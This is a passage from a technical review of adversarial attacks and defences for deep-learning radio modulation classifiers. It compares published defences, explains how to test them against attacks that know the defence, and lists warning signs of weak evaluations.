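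Fine-tuning without deleting any positions did considerably worse, especially against strong attacks, but the researchers did not try deleting randomly chosen positions, so it is unclear how much the Shapley values contribute. The algorithm also generates the attacked signals before fine-tuning begins, and an attacker who computed new perturbations against the fine-tuned classifier would be harder to stop.

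The method needs labelled signals altered by the same attack as the unknown ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that the transmitter send known signals first, which works only on a cooperative link. A small number may be enough, since accuracy with 40 labelled signals was almost the same as with 330 up to $\varepsilon = 0.075$, although it was about 9 points lower at 0.1.

### A defence for attacks unknown in advance

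A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can train on clean signals alone. Zheng and colleagues do this with their purifying autoencoder, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{consis}}.$$

The terms penalise reconstruction errors, too many active features, and differences in meaning between the purified signal and the original. The three training stages introduce them in that order. The weight $\lambda_1$ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 during the second stage. The weight $\lambda_2$ starts at 0.1 in the third stage and grows by 0.04 with each pass through the data.

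In operation, the threshold for abnormal features comes from the statistics of the features themselves, so the autoencoder needs no information about the attack.

According to the paper's summary, a transformer with the defence in place had accuracies from 83.2% to 89.3% across four kinds of attack. A convolutional network did slightly worse.

| Attack | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
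| White-box, aimed at a chosen label | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| White-box, any wrong label | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Black-box, aimed at a chosen label | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Black-box, any wrong label | 87.7% | 89.3% |

The paper's own table has 89.4% for the last transformer figure, but it also gives an attack success rate of 10.7%, which fits 89.3%.

The targeted white-box attack made the transformer mislabel 16.8% of signals, although only 9.7% got the label the attacker wanted, while the untargeted attack made it mislabel 14.3%. The untargeted attack should have caused at least as many errors as the targeted one, because any wrong label is easier to produce than a particular one. The untargeted attacks were therefore weaker than they could have been, which fits the small effect of removing the autoencoder. The framework needs testing against stronger untargeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues leave a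 faster version and performance at very low SNR to future work.

### Adversarial training and an autoencoder on the same classifier

Comparisons between defences are hard to interpret when the classifiers differ. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Communication* (Hwang, Choi and Hwang, 2026) tested two defences on one version of VT-CNN2, using all SNRs in RML2016.10a. The defences were adversarial training on a mixture of clean and FGSM signals, and a denoising autoencoder in front of the classifier.

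| | Clean | FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.0% | 17.6% | 10.8% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial training | 51.5% | 33.5% | 15.4% | 40.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 53.9% | 17.5% | 21.2% | 32.8% |

Adversarial training worked better than the autoencoder against FGSM and C&W, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The autoencoder worked better against DeepFool but did not help against FGSM. At SNRs of 0 dB and above, FGSM reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from about 79% to 31%, and adversarial training raised it to about 51%.

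The autoencoder returned clean signals almost unchanged. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it also smoothed away details that distinguish the modulations, but accuracy on clean signals barely changed, so it more likely failed to remove the perturbation. One autoencoder's failure is weak evidence against reconstruction in general, since Liu and colleagues' denoiser outperformed adversarial training.

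The DeepFool and C&W columns are less informative than the FGSM one. DeepFool has no power limit, so it can keep accuracy low even against a more robust classifier by using a larger perturbation. The size of that perturbation would be a better measure of robustness. The C&W attack used a weight of only 0.0001 for the term that changes the label, compared with 1 for the term that keeps the perturbation small, which probably explains why this normally strong attack did less damage than a single FGSM step.

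### Five questions for choosing a defence

The published results can't be used to rank all the defences, because the attacks, datasets and scoring rules differ too much. But answering five questions about the receiver rules out many of the options.

1. May the receiver refuse to answer? If so, a detector can prevent wrong labels that no classifier would get right. If every signal needs a label, a detector is useful only if the receiver has another way to find it.

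2. Can the owner retrain the classifier? If so, adversarial training is the place to start, because it adds no work at run time. If the classifier is a finished product, the defence has to go in front of it. Liu and colleagues' denoiser is quick to train and gives some protection against NES, an attack that estimates gradients using only the classifier's answers. At their usual setting, accuracy was 66% at the lowest strength of this attack and 43% at the highest, compared with 70% on clean signals. Retraining after deployment is harder, since Owfi and colleagues point out that a receiver in the field has few labelled signals and little time or computing power.

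3. How much delay and computing can the receiver afford? A receiver that takes a million samples a second gets a new 128-sample window every 0.128 milliseconds. *PhyCal* (2026), a study of calibrating modulation classifiers, measured 3.88 milliseconds per signal for a residual network on one thread of a desktop processor, and 0.015 milliseconds on a graphics card that handled 256 signals at a time. An added calibration step raised these times to 5.78 and 0.060 milliseconds. The graphics card could keep up with a continuous recording even with the extra step, whereas the single thread could classify only about one window in 30 without it.

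4. Which SNRs matter? The owner should train, tune and test the defence at those SNRs only. Hwang and colleagues' undefended classifier averaged 54% over the whole dataset but about 80% at 0 dB and above. If the receiver has to work at low SNR, a perturbation as strong as the noise can make different modulations identical, and refusing to answer may be the only sensible response.

5. How much clean accuracy can the receiver lose? Suppose a defence costs $c$ points on clean signals and gains $g$ points under attack. If an error under attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the defence pays off when the share of attacked signals exceeds

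$$\frac{c}{c + k\,g}.$$

For Hwang and colleagues' adversarial training under FGSM, with $k = 1$, this is 14%. If only 1% of signals are attacked, errors under attack would have to be about 16 times as harmful as ordinary ones for the training to be worthwhile.

The next table gives answers to the questions for two receivers: the regulator's monitoring station, now with several graphics cards, and a battery-powered sensor that identifies the modulation of its own incoming data packets.

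| | Monitoring station | Battery-powered sensor |
|---|---|---|
| May it refuse? | Yes, most signals last for many windows | Seldom, because it needs the label to read the packet |
| Can the owner retrain? | Yes, at any time | Only in the factory |
| Delay and computing | Ample, and it can store signals for later | One quick pass through a small network |
| SNR | 10 dB and above | 10 dB and above on a normal link |
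| Clean accuracy | Small loss only, since attacks are rare | Small loss only, since each error costs a packet |

### The monitoring station

The station can combine a trained-in defence with a detector. Its best starting point is probably the transformer with an adversarial indicator token, which includes both. Zhang and colleagues argue that a separate rejection step lengthens processing and requires maintaining two kinds of model, and neural rejection was far slower in their tests. At the transformer's measured speed, two cards could check every window of a continuous recording. No study directly compares the transformer with the hybrid defence, so a station that already uses a convolutional network could reasonably try the hybrid first.

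Under strong attacks, the operator can expect warnings from this system more than correct labels. The operator can store flagged windows for slower methods, such as classifying several noisy copies of each window and taking a vote.

When attacks are rare, the main obstacle to using a robust classifier is its lower accuracy on clean signals. The station could keep its ordinary classifier for signals that look clean and use the robust one only for signals the detector flags, much as SHAP-AFT does. But a perturbation that evades the detector then reaches the ordinary classifier, which is more sensitive to it. If the station has spare computing capacity, it is safer to run both classifiers on every window and accept a label only when they agree. An attacker must then make both give the same wrong label, but the station also loses clean windows on which they disagree. This arrangement needs a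 separate test in which the attack targets both classifiers and the detector together.

### The battery-powered sensor

For the sensor, robustness has to be built into the network's weights before the device ships. Voting over 100 noisy copies of each signal would use 100 times the energy per label, and a large denoiser would use more power than the classifier.

Baishya and Manoj (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, made VT-CNN2 smaller and more robust in three steps. They trained it to imitate a network with over three times as many weights, removed 96.5% of the weights in its largest layer, and then adversarially trained it on a mixture of PGD and FGSM signals. Training on the mixture worked better against PGD than training on PGD signals alone, and FGSM signals take little computation to generate.

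The pruned network had a clean accuracy of 73.4% at an SNR of 10 dB, compared with 67.0% for a standard VT-CNN2 after the same adversarial training. Under PGD at a PNR of 0 dB, the pruned network was about 20 points more accurate than the standard VT-CNN2. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points, from 75.6%.

Pruning saves much more memory than energy. It leaves about 221,000 of 2.83 million weights. But the convolutional layers apply their few weights at every position in the window, and in the standard design they need about six times as many multiplications as the pruned layer did before pruning. The total number of multiplications therefore falls by only about a seventh.

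A small transformer is the main alternative. The one in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* has 230,699 weights, compared with 801,675 for the network it was distilled from. At a PNR of −10 dB, it was 71.7% accurate under FGM and about 63% under PGD, roughly 13 percentage points better than ordinary adversarial training on both. It is less robust against stronger perturbations, so the manufacturer would have to compare the two designs at the power limit in the sensor's specification.

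The sensor can also detect misclassifications without a separate detector, because data packets usually carry a checksum, a short code that reveals errors in the received data. If the classifier outputs the wrong modulation, the data will almost certainly fail this check. The sensor can then try the second most probable modulation, or request the correct one from the transmitter. The monitoring station can't use this check, because the format of the signals it receives is unknown.

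## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most of the accuracy figures behind these choices come from the people who designed the defences, and depend on how hard they tried to break them. The most common fault is testing with an attack that ignores the defence. For example, a denoiser can look strong simply because the testers left it out when computing the perturbation.

### Why the attack has to pass through the defence

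With a processing step $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, the gradient an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y), \qquad z = g(x),$$

where $J_g$, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each output of $g$ changes with each input. A classifier-only attack leaves out $J_g$ and computes the other factor at $x$ instead of at $z$, so it wastes power on changes that $g$ removes, as the ordinary attacks did in Wen and colleagues' filter experiment.

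Even a test that includes the whole defence can make it look stronger than it is, because some defences give the attacker gradients that are missing, random or unusable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how to attack the defence in each case.

When a defence rounds or selects, for example by replacing features with codewords, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output the same. The gradient is then zero, even though a larger change would alter the output. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the output of $g$ resembles its input, as a denoiser's does, the attacker can treat $J_g$ as the identity and use $\nabla_z L(f(z), y)$. This makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more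 steps.

Gradients are random when the defence adds noise or makes random choices. A perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages over $n$ draws,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y),$$

where $r_i$ is the randomness in draw $i$.

A defence that applies a network many times in a row can make the attacker's gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can sometimes avoid computing gradients through these repeated steps by searching only among signals that the defence leaves unchanged. For a reconstruction model, these are signals that already look clean.

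### What happened when researchers attacked published defences again

Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the new attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of them and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences trained the classifier on perturbed images and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. The more accurate one used standard adversarial training with PGD, and the new attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

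By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some test against an informed attacker, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, and the successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that such tests cannot be automated.

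Diffusion models are hard to test with an exact gradient because they clean an image in many steps, and storing every step to compute the gradient takes a great deal of memory. The original DiffPure evaluation used an approximate gradient and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, moved the intermediate images off the graphics card and recomputed each step when they needed its gradient. With the exact gradient, robust accuracy was 42.75% at the same perturbation limit. An earlier re-evaluation, cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), found 45.83%.

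Approximate gradients remain common. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) repeats a 2023 warning that DiffPure's method overestimates robustness, and instead approximates gradients using a shortened version of the cleaning process. *NADD* (January 2026) describes this shortcut as the most precise approximation available. However, exact gradients are now practical. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), which studies defences for AI agents that read web pages as images, computes them through every step of several diffusion defences and averages them over the noise.

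Careless scoring can also exaggerate an attack's strength. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on the same kind of defence, had reportedly cut accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues re-tested it and used 50 random runs of the defence to decide each label, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn against counting an image as broken as soon as one run fails. Suppose a randomised defence gives the wrong label in 5% of runs without any attack, and the tester counts the attack as successful if an error occurs at any of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the tester would count 99.4% of the inputs as broken even if the attack did nothing. The tester should finish the attack, then score its final perturbation with new random draws.

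The lowest accuracy figures should be read with care. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion defence, but this figure is based on only 64 images. Attacking even that many took two large graphics processors two days.

Liu and colleagues' radio denoiser should be far easier to test. It runs once, adds no noise and is an ordinary differentiable network, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient in one backward pass.

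### The test, step by step

1. Fix the power limit as a PNR or PSR and state where in the receiver it applies. Test several levels, and measure the power that each perturbation actually uses. A limit on individual values can leave much of the permitted power unused, as it did for BIM in the SHAP-AFT experiments.

2. Attack the classifier without its defence, using FGSM, PGD and C&W. This checks the attack code. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, PGD should bring an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero. Keep the perturbations for step 5.

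3. Attack the complete system with gradients that pass through every part of it. The table below shows how to handle each kind of defence.

4. Continue until more steps and new random starting points make no difference. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues ran PGD for ten. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a longer attack with a fresh start lowered one defence's accuracy by another 15 percentage points and another's by only 2.5.

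5. Add attacks that need no gradients, such as NES and the Square attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. Also try the perturbations from step 2 and others computed on substitute networks. Count a signal as robust only if the system handles it correctly under every attack.

6. Raise the power limit until accuracy collapses. At a PSR of 3 dB, an attacker with full control of the samples can replace any signal with an equally strong one of another modulation, so accuracy should be close to zero. If it isn't, the attack is failing.

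7. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, flagged attacks and false alarms separately, for each SNR and each modulation. This takes more signals than many studies use. With 1,000 signals in eleven classes, an accuracy of about 50% for one class has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

8. Repeat the test with a simulated channel, and let the attacker average the gradient over random fading, phase and timing. Then, if possible, send the signal and the perturbation from two separate radios. To set the PNR, measure the receiver's noise with both radios silent, then switch on only the attacker's. At 0 dB the power should double. A run with random noise in place of the perturbation shows how much damage comes from power alone.

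| Part of the defence | How the attack handles it |
|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Uses the exact gradient, since the filter is linear |
| Denoiser or autoencoder | Uses the exact gradient through the network |
| Codebook | Selects codewords normally, then passes the gradient back as if there had been no selection |
| Added noise or random selection | Averages the gradient over about 20 draws |
| Vote over noisy copies | Averages the class probabilities of the copies and follows the gradient of the average |
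| Detector | Looks for a wrong label and a silent detector at the same time |
| Switch between two classifiers | Attacks each route separately and keeps whichever perturbation works |

Detectors need a carefully chosen objective. The attack on the adversarial indicator token adds a classification loss and a detection loss, but the sum can grow while the alarm stays on. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. If $s_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, and $d$ stands for the detector's two scores, one such objective is

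$$\min\left(\max_{c \neq y} s_c - s_y,\;\; d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{attacked}}\right),$$

which is positive only if the label is wrong and the detector is silent. Another approach suits detectors that examine the network's inner features, as neural rejection does. The attacker picks a clean signal of another class and perturbs the target until its features match.

These tests take little computing time for radio classifiers. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per window. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for their transformer, attacking 1,000 windows would take roughly 20 minutes on one desktop graphics processor, assuming a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

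### Warning signs

Some results are suspicious because a competent attacker could have done better by other means. Athalye and colleagues list five such results, and the radio experiments suggest a few more.

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attack could have taken the same step. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, C&W did less damage than a single step of FGSM.
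- An attack without access to the network beats one with full access, although the informed attacker could have used the same perturbation.
- An attack aimed at one particular wrong label causes more errors than one that accepts any wrong label, as in Zheng and colleagues' white-box results.
- Random perturbations fool the classifier on signals where the gradient attack failed.
- More power hardly helps. With Liu and colleagues' denoiser at its usual setting, doubling the PGD limit from 0.1 to 0.2 permits four times the power, yet accuracy fell by only about 5 percentage points.
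- Accuracy is higher under attack than without one. At a start time of 0.70, the same system was about 1 percentage point more accurate under PGD than on clean signals, and 2 points more accurate under BIM. An attacker who did nothing would have caused more errors.
- Accuracy stays well above zero when the limit is enormous. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, two defences kept accuracies of 30% and 35% at a limit of 128/255, enough to turn any area under the attacker's control a uniform grey. The remaining correct decisions should then come from guessing or from parts of the page that the attacker could not change.
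- Adding a defence to adversarial training makes the classifier less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues saw this repeatedly, and blame weak attacks during training.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case. A designer who finds no successful attack has shown only that the attacks tried so far fail, and needs a certificate to rule out others.

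### When AutoAttack does less damage than PGD

Liu and colleagues' results contain another warning sign. At the usual start time and a limit of 0.1, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (46.73%) than under PGD (42.30%), even though two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of PGD.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack minus accuracy under PGD, in percentage points. A positive number means that AutoAttack did less damage.

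| Start time | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.10 | −6.6 | −6.7 | −4.0 | +4.4 | +11.4 |
| Limit 0.15 | −5.8 | −5.7 | −1.1 | +3.6 | +10.4 |
| Limit 0.20 | −9.5 | −9.6 | −4.0 | +0.7 | +3.4 |

AutoAttack does more damage when the denoiser changes the signal a lot (low start times) and less when it changes the signal only slightly. This pattern is the same at every limit, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

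Liu and colleagues may have run AutoAttack for too few iterations. They used ten, while the standard version uses 100 for its gradient attacks and up to 5,000 queries for the Square attack. But if the attack were merely weak, it would have done less damage at every start time, and it did more damage at low start times.

A better explanation for the right side of the table is that AutoAttack stopped too early. It combines four attacks and normally drops a signal from the remaining ones as soon as one succeeds. If it targets the classifier alone, an attack succeeds by fooling the undefended classifier, and AutoAttack doesn't look for a perturbation that would survive the denoiser. It also loses the advantage of combining four attacks, because the denoiser faces only one perturbation per signal. One of the four, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which light denoising can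 easily undo. The accuracies fit this explanation. Accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.1 rose steadily with the start time. It also did so under DeepFool and C&W, which look for small perturbations too, but not under PGD.

Early stopping doesn't explain the left side. At a start time of 0.70, accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.33%, more than 5 points below clean accuracy, whereas PGD did not lower accuracy. Perhaps one of AutoAttack's four attacks produces changes that heavy denoising preserves, but Liu and colleagues do not report them separately. The scale of the data is another possible cause. Their definition of an attack keeps every value between 0 and 1, as for image pixels, but I/Q samples can be negative. If the attack programs rescaled or clipped the signals differently, the same perturbation limit would allow different perturbation power.

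Measuring the power of both sets of perturbations would settle the question of scale, but running PGD and AutoAttack against the denoiser and classifier together is more important. Liu and colleagues don't state whether they did this, but their definition of an attack mentions only the classifier, and the anomaly is hard to explain if the attacks included the denoiser.

Until someone does this, neither 46.73% nor 42.30% is a good estimate of the system's robustness. MIM, with the same limit and start time, already lowered accuracy to 34.60%. Apart from sampling error, the true figure cannot be higher than that, and a defence-aware attack would probably lower accuracy further.

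### How researchers tested the main radio defences

In this table, "defence-aware" means that the attack took the whole defence into account. L∞ limits apply to each value in the window.

| Defence | Data | Attacks and limits | Defence-aware? | Over the air? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial indicator token (Zhang and colleagues) | RML2016.10a at 10 dB; a second simulated dataset with fading | FGM and PGD, PNR up to 0 dB; BIM with an L∞ limit | Yes | No |
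| Adversarial training with neural rejection (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues) | RML2016.10a at 10 dB | PGD, main results at PNR −10 dB | Yes | No |
| Low-pass filter with added noise (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues) | RML2016.10a | FGSM and PGD, ε from 0.005 | Not stated | No |
| Subtraction (Bahramali and colleagues) | RML2016.10a at 10 dB | Universal perturbations at several PSRs | Partly: they vary to make subtraction fail | No; simulated phase shifts |
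| VQVAE before the classifier (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic) | Six simulated waveforms, high SNR | FGSM and PGD, L∞ up to 0.2 | No | No |
| Codebook inside the classifier (same study) | Same | Same | Yes | No |
| Flow-matching denoiser (Liu and colleagues) | RML2018.01A at 10 dB | PGD, BIM, MIM and AutoAttack, 0.1 to 0.2; three others | Not stated | No |
| Adversarial training (Maroto and colleagues) | RML2018.01A, all SNRs | PGD, PSR −25 to −15 dB | Yes | No; simulated noise |
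| SHAP-AFT (Dong and colleagues) | RML2016.10a above 7 dB | FGSM, BIM and PGD, L∞ 0.025 to 0.1; C&W | No | No |
| Time and frequency ensemble (Sahay and colleagues) | Four modulations at a time | FGSM and BIM, PNR up to 10 dB | No | No |

Only four of these ten defences were clearly tested against an attack on the complete system, and none was tested against a perturbation sent by radio. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic left out transmission because they were protecting stored samples.

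Tests against an attacker who knows the defence vary widely in strength. The published algorithm for the PGD attack on the indicator token repeats its steps until the signal is misclassified and the detector does not flag it. The algorithm sets no maximum number of steps, but the system still flagged 68% of attacked signals at a PNR of 0 dB, so the attack must have stopped before evading the detector on those signals. Without knowing when it stopped, one cannot tell whether a longer attack would have evaded the detector more often.

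### Why accuracies from different papers cannot be ranked

The same value of $\varepsilon$ can describe attacks of very different strength. In Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler's experiments, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ was the change to each of the 256 values in a window, which put the perturbation about 2 dB below the signal. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used the same dataset but defined $\varepsilon$ as a limit on the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. If the signals have the same scale, 0.005 then puts the perturbation about 26 dB below the signal, with roughly 250 times less power than the perturbation in the first experiments.

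Sometimes a paper omits the signal scale, which readers need to convert its perturbation limits into a PSR. At the original scale of RML2016.10a, the strongest FGSM perturbation in the SHAP-AFT experiments would have about 250 times the power of the signal. Dong and colleagues describe FGSM's changes as imperceptible, so they must have rescaled the signals, but they don't give the factor.

The classification tasks also differ in difficulty. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1, the classifier with a built-in codebook was about 90% accurate, while Liu and colleagues' system reached 42%. But the codebook classifier had to distinguish six waveforms at high SNR, and Liu and colleagues' system had to distinguish 24 modulations at 10 dB. Guessing would score 17% on the first task and 4% on the second.

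Papers also differ in how they count rejected signals, which test signals they attack and which SNRs they include in an average.

Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, but they can still be unfair if the attack accounts for one defence and not the other. Testing every defence on the same perturbed signals doesn't help, because whichever defence the attacker ignored has an advantage. A fair comparison uses the same classifier, data and power limit, and computes a new attack against each complete system. It should also cover several power limits and SNRs, because the ranking may change, as it did among the start times of Liu and colleagues' denoiser.
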